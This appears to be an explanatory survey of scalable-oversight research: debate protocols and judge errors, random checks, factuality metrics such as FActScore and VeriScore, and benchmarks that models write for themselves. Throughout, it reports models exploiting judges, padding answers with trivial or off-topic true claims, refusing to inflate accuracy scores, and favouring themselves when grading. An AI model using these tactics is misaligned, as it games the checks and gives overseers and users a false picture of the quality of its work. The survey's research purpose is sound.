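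Enforcing the limit on Bob is difficult too, because a list of every question he might overrule would be far too long to write down. Irving's solution is to save a copy of Bob, called Cliff, after the main question is known but before the debate begins. The judge asks Cliff whether Bob may overrule the answer to a question, then resets Cliff to the saved state so that his earlier answers cannot influence later ones. Alice and Bob both know how Cliff will respond.

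The judge tests Cliff on questions drawn at random from μ. If the limit is 1% and the judge draws 1,000 questions, Cliff will claim about 10 of them if it claims right up to the limit, and about 30 if it claims 3% of all questions. Neither debater influences the draw, so neither can hide an oversized set by steering. The test works only if the judge can sample from μ, which is easy for the induced distribution and may be impossible for the natural one.

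Cliff also has to work out a great deal before the debate starts, since he must recognise human errors on questions nobody has raised yet. Irving suggests building Cliff gradually as the debate moves down the tree, but does not know how to do this, because different branches can lead to the same questions.

### Wei Dai's objections

In the comments on the post, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose ε. Irving had written that assumptions about humans should be testable by experiment, but many important questions have no true answers to compare with the human's.

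Irving replied that developers can sometimes get more accurate answers by spending more, for example on teams with more expertise and time. If they also know μ, which he concedes is hard to know, they can compare those answers with the ordinary judge's. This would count the judge's errors that the team avoids, but not those they share.

Irving also suggested setting ε by what is practical. Developers would raise it until the AI stopped making progress on some useful task, such as safety research, and then lower it slightly. He said this option "isn't amazing". It finds the largest ε that the work can tolerate, but the human's error rate might be higher than that.

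Dai's other objection was that Bob's allowance might cover every question that matters. He imagined replacing the human with an oracle that always knows whether a computer program eventually stops. Alice and Bob debate whether a particular program stops, and μ is uniform over all programs. Questions relevant to this program are a tiny fraction of the total, so Bob can overrule all of them. Even though the oracle never errs, Alice loses unless she can prove her answer without it.

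The same thing could happen with ordinary questions. In a pool of a million questions with ε at 1%, Bob may overrule 10,000 answers. If only 3,000 questions bear on the topic, he can overrule all of their answers, so redundancy among them won't help Alice.

Dai noted that his argument assumes Bob picks his set after seeing the main question, and he asked whether that was right. The procedure with Cliff works in that order. If Bob had to pick the set before seeing the question, a dishonest Bob could not aim his whole allowance at one topic. An honest Bob would not need to aim it, because the human's errors are the same whatever the debate is about, but he would have to know those errors across every topic in advance. That makes Irving's worry about how much Cliff must work out beforehand more serious. Measuring ε within each topic would also limit Bob, but then someone has to draw the boundaries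 between topics, and the human may be much worse on some topics than on others.

### Evidence that debaters can find the judge's errors

This matters only if debaters can find the questions that people get wrong. Irving describes an example in a 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*. In debate experiments with people, one winning strategy that emerged was to steer the discussion into confusing territory and mislead the judge there. This is an anecdote, and Irving gives no rate, but it is the behaviour that his post is meant to guard against.

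*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, a 2026 experiment, measured the effect of letting AI agents choose what a judge model sees of an image. When the judge received no further training, its accuracy fell under consultancy as the agent became more capable, but stayed flat under debate. Debate barely beat a method with no arguing agents, which combined the judge's verdicts on several random selections from the image. When the researchers trained the judges as well, debate was about as effective as consultancy. The opponent in debate seems to have helped mainly by limiting how far an agent could exploit the judge, and random selection did that almost as well.

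Debaters may not need training to exploit a judge's errors. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* reports that generating several speeches and keeping the best one is enough to produce this "judge hacking" in certain cases. In their mathematics debates, Kenton and colleagues told the judge to mark a solution wrong if it cited an advanced theorem without a complete proof. This was meant to stop debaters from relying on theorems that the judge could not check and that might not exist.

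The human evidence comes mainly from Liu and colleagues, who found that manipulative rhetoric in detective debates shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it. The debates covered four stories. One side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, and each had three turns, one to set out facts, one to argue and one to rebut. The team rewrote only the manipulated side's later turns, using one of four styles: jargon, logical fallacies, greater length, or repeating early information as an anchor. They applied each style to each side in two versions, which produced 64 manipulated debates across the four stories, and included one plain debate per story. Each participant judged a single debate and earned a bonus for naming the culprit.

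The estimated shift ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length. None of the four estimates was statistically significant alone, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance. The study therefore suggests that manipulative rhetoric has an effect overall, but it does not show which kind is most dangerous.

Only 30% of participants who saw a manipulated debate could say afterwards which side had used the manipulation. Those participants sided with the manipulator 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest, so nearly six in ten sided with the manipulator overall. Spotting the manipulation may have helped people resist it. But participants were asked about it after giving their verdict, and someone who has just rejected a side may be more likely to call it biased.

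Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% of the time when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order. But the order was fixed within each story, so the two figures also come from different pairs of stories, and one pair may have been harder. Either way, a party that could choose the story and the speaking order would have a lot to gain.

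Among participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. If physical evidence leads judges to the culprit, a debater with a false case would benefit from steering the discussion towards motive and opportunity. The study did not test this, because its debaters argued about one fixed question and followed a plan the researchers had set. It shows that an arguing party can induce people to make errors, but not how often trained debaters would learn to steer towards those errors.

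### Whether a jury would help

Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, argue that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win, and call for solutions. According to Carro and colleagues, who tested some of their ideas, the three propose replacing the single judge with a diverse jury. They also warn that a majority vote preserves any bias that most jurors share, and that average accuracy doesn't capture the worst case among the claims an adversary can reach, which is what counts.

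A small calculation shows why both warnings matter. Suppose each of seven jurors is wrong on a fixed 20% of questions. If they all have the same blind spots, the majority is also wrong on 20%. If their blind spots are independent, the majority is wrong on only 3.3%. That is a large improvement when questions are drawn at random, but a debater who can steer the debate to a question in that 3.3% will still win every time, although it has to search about six times as many questions to find one.

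In the human experiments by Carro and colleagues, the best method was a vote weighted by each person's confidence. It was right 45.8% of the time before debate and 65.3% after. Individual judges in the main debate condition were right 57.6% of the time.

For AI judges, the make-up of the jury mattered more than its size, and going from three judges to seven brought no significant improvement. When seven judges based on different models discussed a debate, their accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. With seven copies of one model, it fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, which was not a significant change. In three-judge juries made of copies, minority judges who were right gave up their answer 26% of the time, while those who were wrong corrected theirs only 18% of the time. The judges in the diverse juries also had different demographic personas, so the gain may not come from the mix of models.

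The debaters in these experiments defended statements the researchers assigned. Carro and colleagues therefore describe their results as evidence about the average case, and the worst case that Voudouris and colleagues care about remains untested.

### Random checks that the AI cannot steer

Zhang and colleagues offer a guarantee that holds in the worst case for claims that break down into a complete list of requirements. Their example is an AI that proposes a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. Before the dialogue, the organiser lists everything that must be true, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once. The organiser checks each item against fixed records, so the AI's answers cannot change what counts as a conflict.

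Suppose the schedule breaks one of ten requirements. If the organiser checks one requirement at random, the chance of missing the flaw is 90%. After 29 independent draws, it is 0.9^29, or 4.7%. An organiser who accepts the schedule only after 29 passed checks will therefore accept a flawed one less than 5% of the time, whatever the AI says between checks.

Organisers will also want to follow up on the AI's answers, and this gives the AI some influence over what they check next. Zhang and colleagues allow for it by mixing the two kinds of check. Before each round, the organiser fixes a probability λ of making a random check, and otherwise asks whatever the dialogue suggests. The AI sees the question but not which method produced it. In the worst case, the AI steers every follow-up towards a requirement that holds, so only the random checks can expose the flaw. With J requirements, a flawed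 schedule passes each round with probability at most

1 − λ/J.

This bound holds after any dialogue, so the bounds for each round can be multiplied together even though the questions depend on earlier answers. If half the checks are random, the bound is 0.95 per round, and it takes 59 checks to bring false acceptance below 5%. About 30 of them will be random, nearly the same number as before. If the AI steers every check, λ is zero and the bound is 1. The AI can keep directing the organiser to the nine sound requirements, so no number of checks is enough.

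When the organiser carries out each check correctly with probability c, the bound becomes 1 − cλ/J. The paper works out two cases with a list of 100 requirements.

| Requirements | Share of checks that are random | Checks done correctly | Chance that a flaw survives one check, at most | Checks needed for 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | All | 100% | 0.90 | 29 |
| 10 | Half | 100% | 0.95 | 59 |
| 10 | One fifth | 100% | 0.98 | 149 |
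| 10 | None | 100% | 1 | No number is enough |
| 100 | All | 90% | 0.991 | 332 |
| 100 | One fifth | 90% | 0.9982 | 1,663 |

For a list of ten, checking every requirement once would be quicker. Random checks are most useful when each has a good chance of exposing an error, however large the object. Zhang and colleagues give the example of checking a claimed product of two large matrices (tables of numbers). Multiplying both sides of the equation by a random string of zeros and ones exposes a wrong product at least half the time, even if only one entry is wrong. Five such checks reduce the chance of accepting a wrong product to at most about 3%.

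In longer reviews, the organiser also rejects more true claims, because every check is another chance to make a mistake. If the organiser does each check correctly 99% of the time, and any mistake could lead to rejection, the chance of accepting a sound ten-requirement schedule is at least about 75% when all checks are random and at least about 55% when only half are.

The guarantee also depends on knowing c, which raises the problem from Irving's post again. The organiser's reliability must hold after every possible dialogue, including one in which the AI answers accurately but presents its answers in a way that makes the check harder. Zhang and colleagues accept that a success rate averaged over people or tasks does not show this, and they have not yet tested the method on people.

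The paper's simulations had one AI question another, without random checks or a fixed threshold. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended wrong answers to 198 difficult science questions before the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku accepted 6% of the wrong answers, or 9% when Sonnet was told that it faced a smaller model and should keep its defence convincing, a difference that could be due to chance. On harder questions from a test called Humanity's Last Exam, where Sonnet gave its own answers, Haiku accepted 32% of the wrong ones unchanged and only 25% of the right ones. One possible explanation in the paper is that Haiku challenged only the claims it partly understood. If so, the judge avoids difficult questions even when the arguing AI doesn't steer it away from them.

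The 5% limit applies to a single review of a fixed claim, and a revised answer starts a new review, so an AI that submits enough flawed schedules could eventually get one through. Even an AI that cannot steer the checks still chooses which claims to submit. Cryptographers treat that choice separately, under the name "adaptive soundness".

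## Factuality scores computed on claims the model itself wrote

An AI model that writes a biography makes dozens of claims and chooses all of them. Automatic factuality scores split the text into short claims, check each one against a source, and report the share that the source supports. The model is the arguing party and the checker is the judge, but the score describes the model's text rather than the judge's accuracy. The score can mislead even when the checker is right about every claim, because the model can raise it by adding claims that are hard to get wrong.

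### How the scores work

FActScore (2023) introduced the approach that later metrics followed. It uses a language model to break a biography into "atomic" facts, each containing one piece of information, and checks them against Wikipedia. Its successor, SAFE, uses Google Search instead and adds a step that discards irrelevant claims.

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found in *VERISCORE* that SAFE extracts almost everything in a text, including opinions and trivia such as "3.2 is a number". It split a remark about a museum called Longwood House into four overlapping claims, the first being that Longwood House is a place, and each would count separately towards the score. Their own tool, VeriScore, extracts only claims that evidence could settle and checks each against up to ten search results.

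A claim can fail the check without being false. When annotators compared 320 claims with search results, they found 55% supported and 3% contradicted. The search results were inconclusive for the rest, which VeriScore counts as unsupported. A model therefore scores best by making claims that a quick search will confirm, and these are often the least informative.

### Padding a biography

Suppose a model writes a biography with 20 claims, 12 of them true, and scores 60%. It then adds 20 trivially true claims, such as that the subject was a person and had parents. The score rises to 80%, because 32 of 40 claims are now true, but the eight errors remain and the reader has learned nothing new. The trivial claims make up half of those evaluated, a far larger share than they would have in a random sample of the facts a reader wants.

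Padding the output with trivial claims can also make the checker look more accurate. If it correctly judges 16 of the 20 original claims and all 20 trivial ones, its measured accuracy rises from 80% to 90%.

A model can also raise its score by writing less. If it keeps only the five claims it is surest of, and they are all true, it scores 100%. To discourage this, SAFE and VeriScore use a measure called F1@K, which also rewards quantity. Let T be the number of claims, S the number supported, and K the number of supported claims expected from a full answer. Precision is P = S/T, recall is R = min(S/K, 1), and

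F1@K = 2PR/(P + R).

With K = 20, the results are as follows.

| Text | Claims | True claims | Precision | Recall | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original biography | 20 | 12 | 60% | 60% | 0.60 |
| Five surest claims only | 5 | 5 | 100% | 25% | 0.40 |
| Original plus 20 trivial claims | 40 | 32 | 80% | 100% | 0.89 |
| 20 trivial claims only | 20 | 20 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

F1@K penalises short texts but not padded ones, and it gives a perfect score to a text made up of K trivial true claims. When the number of true claims, S, is at most K, the score is 2S/(T + K), where T is the total number of claims. Another true claim adds 2 to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, so the score rises however trivial the claim is. Once S reaches K, the score depends only on precision, which trivial true claims also raise unless it is already 100%.

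The measure also encourages guessing. While a response has fewer than K supported claims, adding a claim raises the expected score if its chance of being true is more than half the current F1@K. For the original biography, that threshold is 30%, compared with 60% under precision alone.

VeriScore sets K to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models under comparison, so models that write long answers raise the target for the others. Song and colleagues acknowledge that F1@K favours longer answers. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) scored the same biographies using values of K taken from different groups of models. One model's score fell from 0.44 to 0.33 as K rose from 5 to 29. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) still used F1@K as their primary measure, and did not check whether claims were relevant.

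### Filtering out obvious and repeated claims

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, showed that models could learn to exploit these scores. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and GPT-2, a much weaker model, to write biographies that were either uninformative or repetitive. They then scored the biographies with FActScore, with and without their own filter, also called CORE.

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
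|---|---|---|
| Mistral, normal | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, uninformative | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, uninformative | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2 scored 28 points higher when it stated the obvious than Mistral did when it wrote normal biographies. Repetition did not work for GPT-2, perhaps because a model has to know at least one fact about a person to repeat.

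CORE runs after a text has been split into claims and before those claims are checked. The user, or a language model, first lists statements that are true of almost anyone in the domain, such as "X is a person" or "X breathes". A second model estimates the probability p of each claim given those statements. Each claim receives a weight of −log p, so a claim that is certain given the list has a weight of zero, and less likely claims have higher weights. CORE then selects the set of claims with the greatest total weight in which no claim follows from another. Ten paraphrases of one fact therefore count once, and claims that follow from the list drop out. If CORE removed all 20 trivial claims from the padded biography, the biography's score would return to 60%.

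In another test, Jiang and colleagues inserted errors into ordinary biographies and then appended filler. With enough filler, the altered texts scored higher on FActScore than the originals, but never with CORE. The filter also worked on texts about culture, geography and medicine, though less completely in some cases; uninformative Mistral texts about geography, for example, still scored 54%.

The filter also changes the scores of honest texts. On medical questions, it lowered the score of Mistral's normal answers from 83.4% to 71.3%. It is unclear which figure is more accurate, because the team did not compare the scores with human judgments. They tested only whether the filter lowered the scores of texts designed to inflate them. Jiang and colleagues also warn that CORE won't stop every kind of manipulation. Its informativeness weight does not test relevance, so detailed facts about the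 wrong subject can pass unless the user adds a separate check.

### When the score becomes a training reward

Off-topic facts became a problem when researchers started using factuality scores as training rewards. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) describe an early experiment in which they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. The model replied that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work, then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. The answer was detailed and had high factual precision but contained almost nothing about Wildes.

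The team, mostly at Meta, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on the reward

S/(T + 1) + λ·log(1 + S) + μ·B.

The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid division by zero, and the second rewards detail. B is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. The team varied λ and μ to see the effect of each term. The figures below are averages over six benchmarks, and the win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

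| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
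| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The model with the highest precision had the lowest win rate. The researchers examined its answers and found that it had inflated both precision and detail with true but general statements that had little to do with the question. Adding the relevance term brought the win rate back above 50% but lowered precision by about 6 points. Increasing the reward for detail pushed the win rate below 50% again.

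Padding an answer doesn't remove its errors, and training with the relevance term halved the number of unsupported claims, so padding cannot explain the whole gain in precision. Some of that drop could still come from the model replacing risky claims with safe ones. No humans checked the study's answers, and versions of VeriScore produced both the training reward and the final score.

Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce this method and four others. They trained the same Llama model with each method and scored its answers to about 490 biography prompts and 250 other factual requests. None of the methods substantially improved on the untrained model. The team defined "filler claims" as claims that the evidence supports but that do not address the prompt. For each method that gave long answers, 36% to 46% of the biographies contained at least one filler claim. Removing irrelevant claims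 lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on the other requests.

Chen and colleagues' reward rose with the number of filler claims. In a run without the relevance term, the model wrote that it had no information about a garden designer named Diego Suarez, then described what garden designers do. That answer scored 0.93 out of 1 for precision. The relevance term can add at most 0.1, and it contributed about 0.03 to an average reward of roughly 0.3 in the run that included it. A model can therefore gain more by switching to an easier subject than it loses on relevance.

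This does not show that training increased filler. The model trained on this reward was at the low end of the range, with filler in 36% of its biographies. It was also trained much less than in the original study, for 11% of the steps and with updates to only a small set of added parameters. Its precision rose by 1 to 3 points, compared with about 20 in the original study on similar prompts. The reproduction shows that the reward favours filler, but the evidence that a model learns to exploit this comes from the longer training by Chen and colleagues.

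Models can also influence their scores by refusing to answer. KnowRL, one of the five methods, rewards a model for declining instead of answering wrongly, and its accuracy measure leaves refusals out. On 500 short questions, Amatya and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 2.0% for the original model to 5.7% for the KnowRL version. The number of correct answers fell from nine to two, but refusals rose from 10% of the questions to 93%, so the KnowRL version's accuracy was calculated on only 35 answers.

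When a model answers from supplied documents, copying them is the safest option. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, trained Qwen3.5-9B to maximise the share of its sentences that the documents supported. That share rose from 87% to 99%, while the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14 and the copied portion grew from 39% to 73%. The answers also contained fewer of the expected facts. When they added a penalty for copying, the model declined 65% of the questions, and two thirds of its sentences added nothing to the question.

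### Relevance checks

The check that Chen and colleagues added compares whole answers, so it needs only one more model verdict per answer. But it cannot identify which claims are filler, and an answer that addresses the question well may win the comparison despite some filler at the end. Chen and colleagues' full training run suggests that the check helps, but Amatya and colleagues found no measurable benefit in a shorter run.

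Checking every claim for relevance is more precise but introduces its own errors. Two of the researchers who ran the reproduction labelled 300 claims by hand to test their automatic filter. Where they agreed with each other, they confirmed 99% of the filter's decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one. Nearly half of the removed claims were therefore relevant, so the drops in precision after filtering overstate the amount of filler. Song and colleagues had already found that SAFE's relevance check discarded claims worth checking. The check was also slow, and together with SAFE's step for rewriting vague claims, it cost at least $1.70 in GPT-4 processing per 100 claims at 2024 prices.

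### Informativeness filters

CORE needs a list of obvious statements for each domain and has to test whether claims follow from one another. A text with 40 claims has 780 pairs to test, each in both directions.

Pham and colleagues use a test that takes less compute. They give the checker the question in place of the documents, and a sentence gets no credit if the question alone supports it. This takes one extra call to the checker for each sentence that the model did not copy. Their full method also gives no credit for copied sentences and rewards each sentence separately, so an empty sentence is not rewarded for appearing in a good answer.

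The training method was tested on four models and five datasets. In the median case, the error rate of the sentences the models wrote themselves fell by 38%, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%. Two AI judges rated the answers about as good as those of the untrained models, and better than those from any other training method in the comparison. Like CORE's informativeness weight, the test does not measure whether a sentence answers the question, so it would credit a specific fact about a side issue if the documents supported it.

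### Checklists fixed before the model writes

A checklist prevents the model from choosing which claims get evaluated. Before the model writes, someone lists the facts that a good answer should contain, and the score is the share of them that the answer covers. If the list for a biography has 20 facts and the text covers 12, it scores 60%, and adding trivial claims that aren't on the list doesn't change the score.

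The weakness is that nothing outside the list affects the score, not even errors. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions, rewarding it for covering the items on lists that language models had written in advance. Its answers became more complete, but also longer and less accurate, and they won only 10.6% of comparisons with the original model's answers.

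The team then added a precision term, which measures the share of sentences that are correct and necessary for covering the list. Each item on the list carries one unit of credit, divided equally among the sentences that address it, so repetition earns no extra credit. With this term, the win rate rose to 68.0%, coverage stayed about the same, and answers were much shorter. However, a true and useful sentence counts as unnecessary if the list's author did not think of its point. The grading models were also less reliable at judging necessity than factual correctness.

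In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) built their lists of supported claims from the untrained model's own answers. They sampled eight answers per question, checked the claims against Wikipedia, and kept the supported ones, minus duplicates and unimportant items. Preparing the lists and training the models that compute the reward took 20 hours. Computing the reward then took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 seconds for FActScore.

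Experiments with Qwen2.5-14B show why a checklist needs a separate measure of truthfulness. Rewarding only performance on the checklist barely changed FActScore, which went from 46.8% to 48.8%. Rewarding only truthfulness, as estimated by a separate model, raised it to 69.6%, but the answers covered much less and won only 36.8% of comparisons with the untrained model's on one benchmark. A combined reward gave a FActScore of 61.2% and a win rate of 94.6%. Selecting by FActScore alone would have favored the model trained only for truthfulness, even though its answers were worse than before training.

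The checklist is fixed during training, but it was built from the model's earlier answers, so it leaves out any fact that the model never mentioned in eight attempts. If the model can produce only 12 of the 20 facts readers want, it can score 100% by covering its whole list, unless someone adds the other eight facts from an outside source.

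## Benchmarks written by the models they rank

Some developers let language models write entire benchmarks, including ones on which the model that wrote them is ranked. That model is then the arguing party, and the judge is whatever marks the answers, such as an answer key, a program or another model. As with factuality scores, the main concern is whether the model's own score is too high.

Model-written questions are cheap. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from experts, offered $500,000 in prizes to attract contributions. The tournament in *The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026), in which 18 models wrote puzzles for one another, cost about $2,350. New questions are also less likely to have appeared in a model's training data, and a stronger model can write harder questions when the old ones become too easy. For some languages, using models may be the only practical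 option because few people are available to write a test.

A model that writes a benchmark and is also ranked by it may choose topics it performs well on or write questions in a style it can easily follow. It may also put a mistake in the answer key and then repeat that mistake when it takes the test.

### Translation tests

In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model gains from writing and grading its own test. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, which were among the best translation systems of 2025. Each model wrote 200 texts per language pair on assigned topics, and all three translated every text. The model that wrote the texts then graded the translations from 1 to 6. The main results cover translation into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. In widely used languages, the models' scores were too close to perfect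 to show much bias.

The team ranked the translations by grade, with 1 as the best. Tied translations share the better rank, so the averages below are under 2.

| Translator | Gemini's benchmark | GPT's benchmark | Claude's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Each model came first on its own benchmark, and Claude came last on both of the others. Self-bias is a model's average rank on its own benchmark minus its average rank on the other two, so a negative figure means that the model ranks higher on its own benchmark. Claude's is 1.12 − 1.67 = −0.55. The other models' benchmarks may be biased too, so self-bias compares a model's rank on its own benchmark with its rank on its rivals' benchmarks, not with an unbiased ranking.

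The team isolated the effect of writing the test by keeping the model-written texts but scoring the translations with MetricX-QE, a separate translation metric. To isolate the effect of grading, it had the models grade translations of human-written texts.

| The model's role | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Grades the translations | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
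| Does both | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

All three models favoured themselves significantly more when they both wrote the texts and did the grading than when they only wrote the texts. Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound. But Gemini and GPT showed more bias when they only graded than when they did both. Xu and colleagues warn that the grading figures are not directly comparable, because the texts were different. Even so, grading seems to be the larger problem, and it would remain if someone else chose the questions. Only the writing bias comes from the choice of questions. In the covariance formula, the model that writes the texts gives more weight to those on which it does well compared with its rivals.

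All three models still favoured themselves when they wrote the texts without reference translations, so writing references cannot be the only cause. It may contribute, because a model that also has to write a reference may avoid passages it cannot translate. Gemini's Bemba texts were much easier to translate when it wrote a reference alongside them, but easier texts change the ranking only if they help the model that wrote them more than its rivals.

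Another possible cause is repetitive writing. About 22% of Gemini's texts in Aymara and Bemba contained heavy repetition. One text about mobile phones repeated a single word more than 50 times, and Gemini's own translation replaced the repetition with "various other activities". The reported percentages imply that Gemini cleaned up 12 of these 89 repetitive texts when translating them, while GPT cleaned up 8 and Claude 5. This difference is too small to explain much of the bias. Claude's own texts had no such repetition, yet Claude had the largest self-bias when it both wrote and graded.

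The team also tested whether more varied texts would help in Aymara and Bemba. From each model's 200 texts, it selected the 50 most similar to the model's other texts, the 50 least similar, and a random 50.

| Grader | Texts used | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate metric | Least varied | −0.24 | −0.30 | −0.21 |
| Separate metric | Random | −0.21 | −0.24 | −0.05 |
| Separate metric | Most varied | −0.17 | −0.20 | +0.05 |
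| The author | Least varied | −0.40 | −0.28 | −0.69 |
| The author | Random | −0.34 | −0.26 | −0.62 |
| The author | Most varied | −0.25 | −0.27 | −0.60 |

Choosing the most varied texts instead of a random selection reduced the writing bias by 0.04 to 0.10. When the model that wrote the texts also graded, only Gemini's bias fell noticeably. Writing the texts in a language the models knew well helped more. When the models wrote in English for translation into Aymara or Bemba, self-bias stayed between −0.15 and +0.14, even though the model that wrote the texts still did the grading.

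### Wrong answer keys

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, studied tests with definite answers, where the author supplies the answer key. Tests differ in difficulty, so they divide a model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models on the same test:

relative score = model's accuracy / average accuracy of the reference models

self-bias = relative score on its own test − relative score on a human-written test.

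Suppose a model scores 66% on its own test, where the reference models average 60%, and 50% on the human test, where the reference models also average 50%. Its relative scores are 1.10 and 1.00, so its self-bias is 0.10. Across seven models, the average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

Some models were probably trained on the human tests, which raises their scores on those tests and makes their self-bias look smaller than it is. A statistical check found signs of this training for two of the seven models in mathematics and four in language understanding.

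To find the causes, the team changed one part of the test at a time. It had each model rephrase human-written questions to measure the effect of style, and write answer keys for human-written questions to measure the effect of wrong answers. To measure the effect of topic choice, it kept each model's own questions but had OpenAI's o3-mini reword and answer them in place of human annotators. Topic choice accounted for a fairly small part of the combined effect, 18% in mathematics and 11% in language understanding. Wrong answers accounted for 67% and 80%, and style for 15% and 9%.

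A model benefits from errors in a key it wrote because it tends to repeat its own mistakes. Suppose a model answers a question with A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time. If it writes the key in one run and takes the test in another, its two answers match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A rival with the opposite preference matches the key only 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. Both figures hold whether the correct answer is A or B. Yuan and colleagues prove that, on average over a group of models, a model matches its own key at least as often as it matches the key of a model drawn at random from the group. This need not hold for every model, since one that often changes its answer may match a consistent model's key more often than its own.

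Their method, Silencer, has several models write tests and corrects each cause separately. The models share their lists of topics before writing, rephrase one another's questions, and review their answer keys after seeing how the others answered. Silencer then pools the questions, taking more from models whose tests give rankings similar to the pooled test's, and recalculates these shares until they stabilize.

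The table shows averages over repeated runs with random subsets of the models. The correlations measure how closely the reference models' scores match their scores on the human test.

| Method | Maths: self-bias | Maths: correlation | Language: self-bias | Language: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single authors, no corrections | 0.121 | 0.79 | 0.080 | 0.68 |
| With the three corrections | 0.100 | 0.84 | 0.052 | 0.71 |
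| Pooled in equal shares | 0.022 | 0.92 | 0.008 | 0.80 |
| Pooled in adjusted shares | 0.014 | 0.94 | 0.001 | 0.83 |

Pooling brought most of the improvement. When seven models contributed questions, each wrote only about a seventh of the pool, so its advantage on its own questions had little effect on its total score. When models contributed equally, average self-bias was 0.031 with three models and 0.008 with seven. The full method used about 30% more tokens (the units of text that models process).

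But pooling cannot remove an error that all the authors share. Such an error would not show up as self-bias, because it gives no author an advantage over the others. The corrections also left many faulty keys in place. As measured with o3-mini, the share of correct answers in the keys rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%.

### Scoring authors for stumping their rivals

Other benchmarks use the conflict of interest by rewarding models for writing questions that their rivals cannot answer. They are inspired by the public mathematics contests of Renaissance Italy. In 1535, Antonio Maria Fior and Niccolò Tartaglia each set the other thirty problems. Tartaglia solved all the problems he was given, and Fior solved none.

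Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *MathDuels*, had 19 models write 30 problems each, five in each of six areas of mathematics. Every model attempted the problems that the other 18 had written. After excluding 11 invalid problems, the team had 559 problems and 10,062 attempts. It scored them with the Rasch model, a standard formula from educational testing, in which a solver with ability s answers a problem of difficulty d correctly with probability

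1 / (1 + e^−(s − d)).

A model has a 50% chance of solving a problem whose difficulty equals its ability, and an 88% chance if its ability is 2 units higher. The method estimates all abilities and difficulties together. A model's author rating is the average difficulty of the problems it wrote, and its overall rating is the average of its solver and author ratings.

Since no model attempts its own problems, none can raise its solver rating by writing easy ones. But a simple percentage score would favor models that write hard problems, because they skip their own. Gemini 3.1 Pro's problems had the lowest success rate, 62.9%, and Gemini was the only contestant that did not have to attempt them. The Rasch model adjusts for this by accounting for each problem's difficulty.

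A model that writes problems could also try to raise its rating by making them unclear or giving wrong answers. If at least one solver disagrees with the author's answer, a verifier model checks whether the problem has a single correct answer and, if so, picks it from those submitted. The team discards problems that don't have one. If the author's answer was wrong, the problem counts towards the author's rating as no harder than the average of the problems the author answered correctly.

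The verifier checks a problem only when at least one solver disagrees with the author, so a mistake they all share would go unnoticed. The verifier was GPT-5.4, which was also a contestant and had the highest solver rating. When the team repeated the check with Gemini 3.1 Pro on 414 problems, the two verifiers agreed on whether to exclude a problem 97.5% of the time. They chose different answers on only two of the problems both kept, and each was wrong once. GPT-5.4 therefore does not seem to have skewed the results in its own favour, though the comparison would miss any errors the two models share.

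### Making authors prove that a puzzle has an answer

In The Token Games, two models take turns writing puzzles as short Python programs. Each program takes an input and returns true or false, and the solver must find an input that makes it return true. The author submits a working input along with the puzzle. If that input fails, the solver gets a point. If it works and the solver also finds one, the round is a draw. If the author's input works and the solver fails, the author gets the point.

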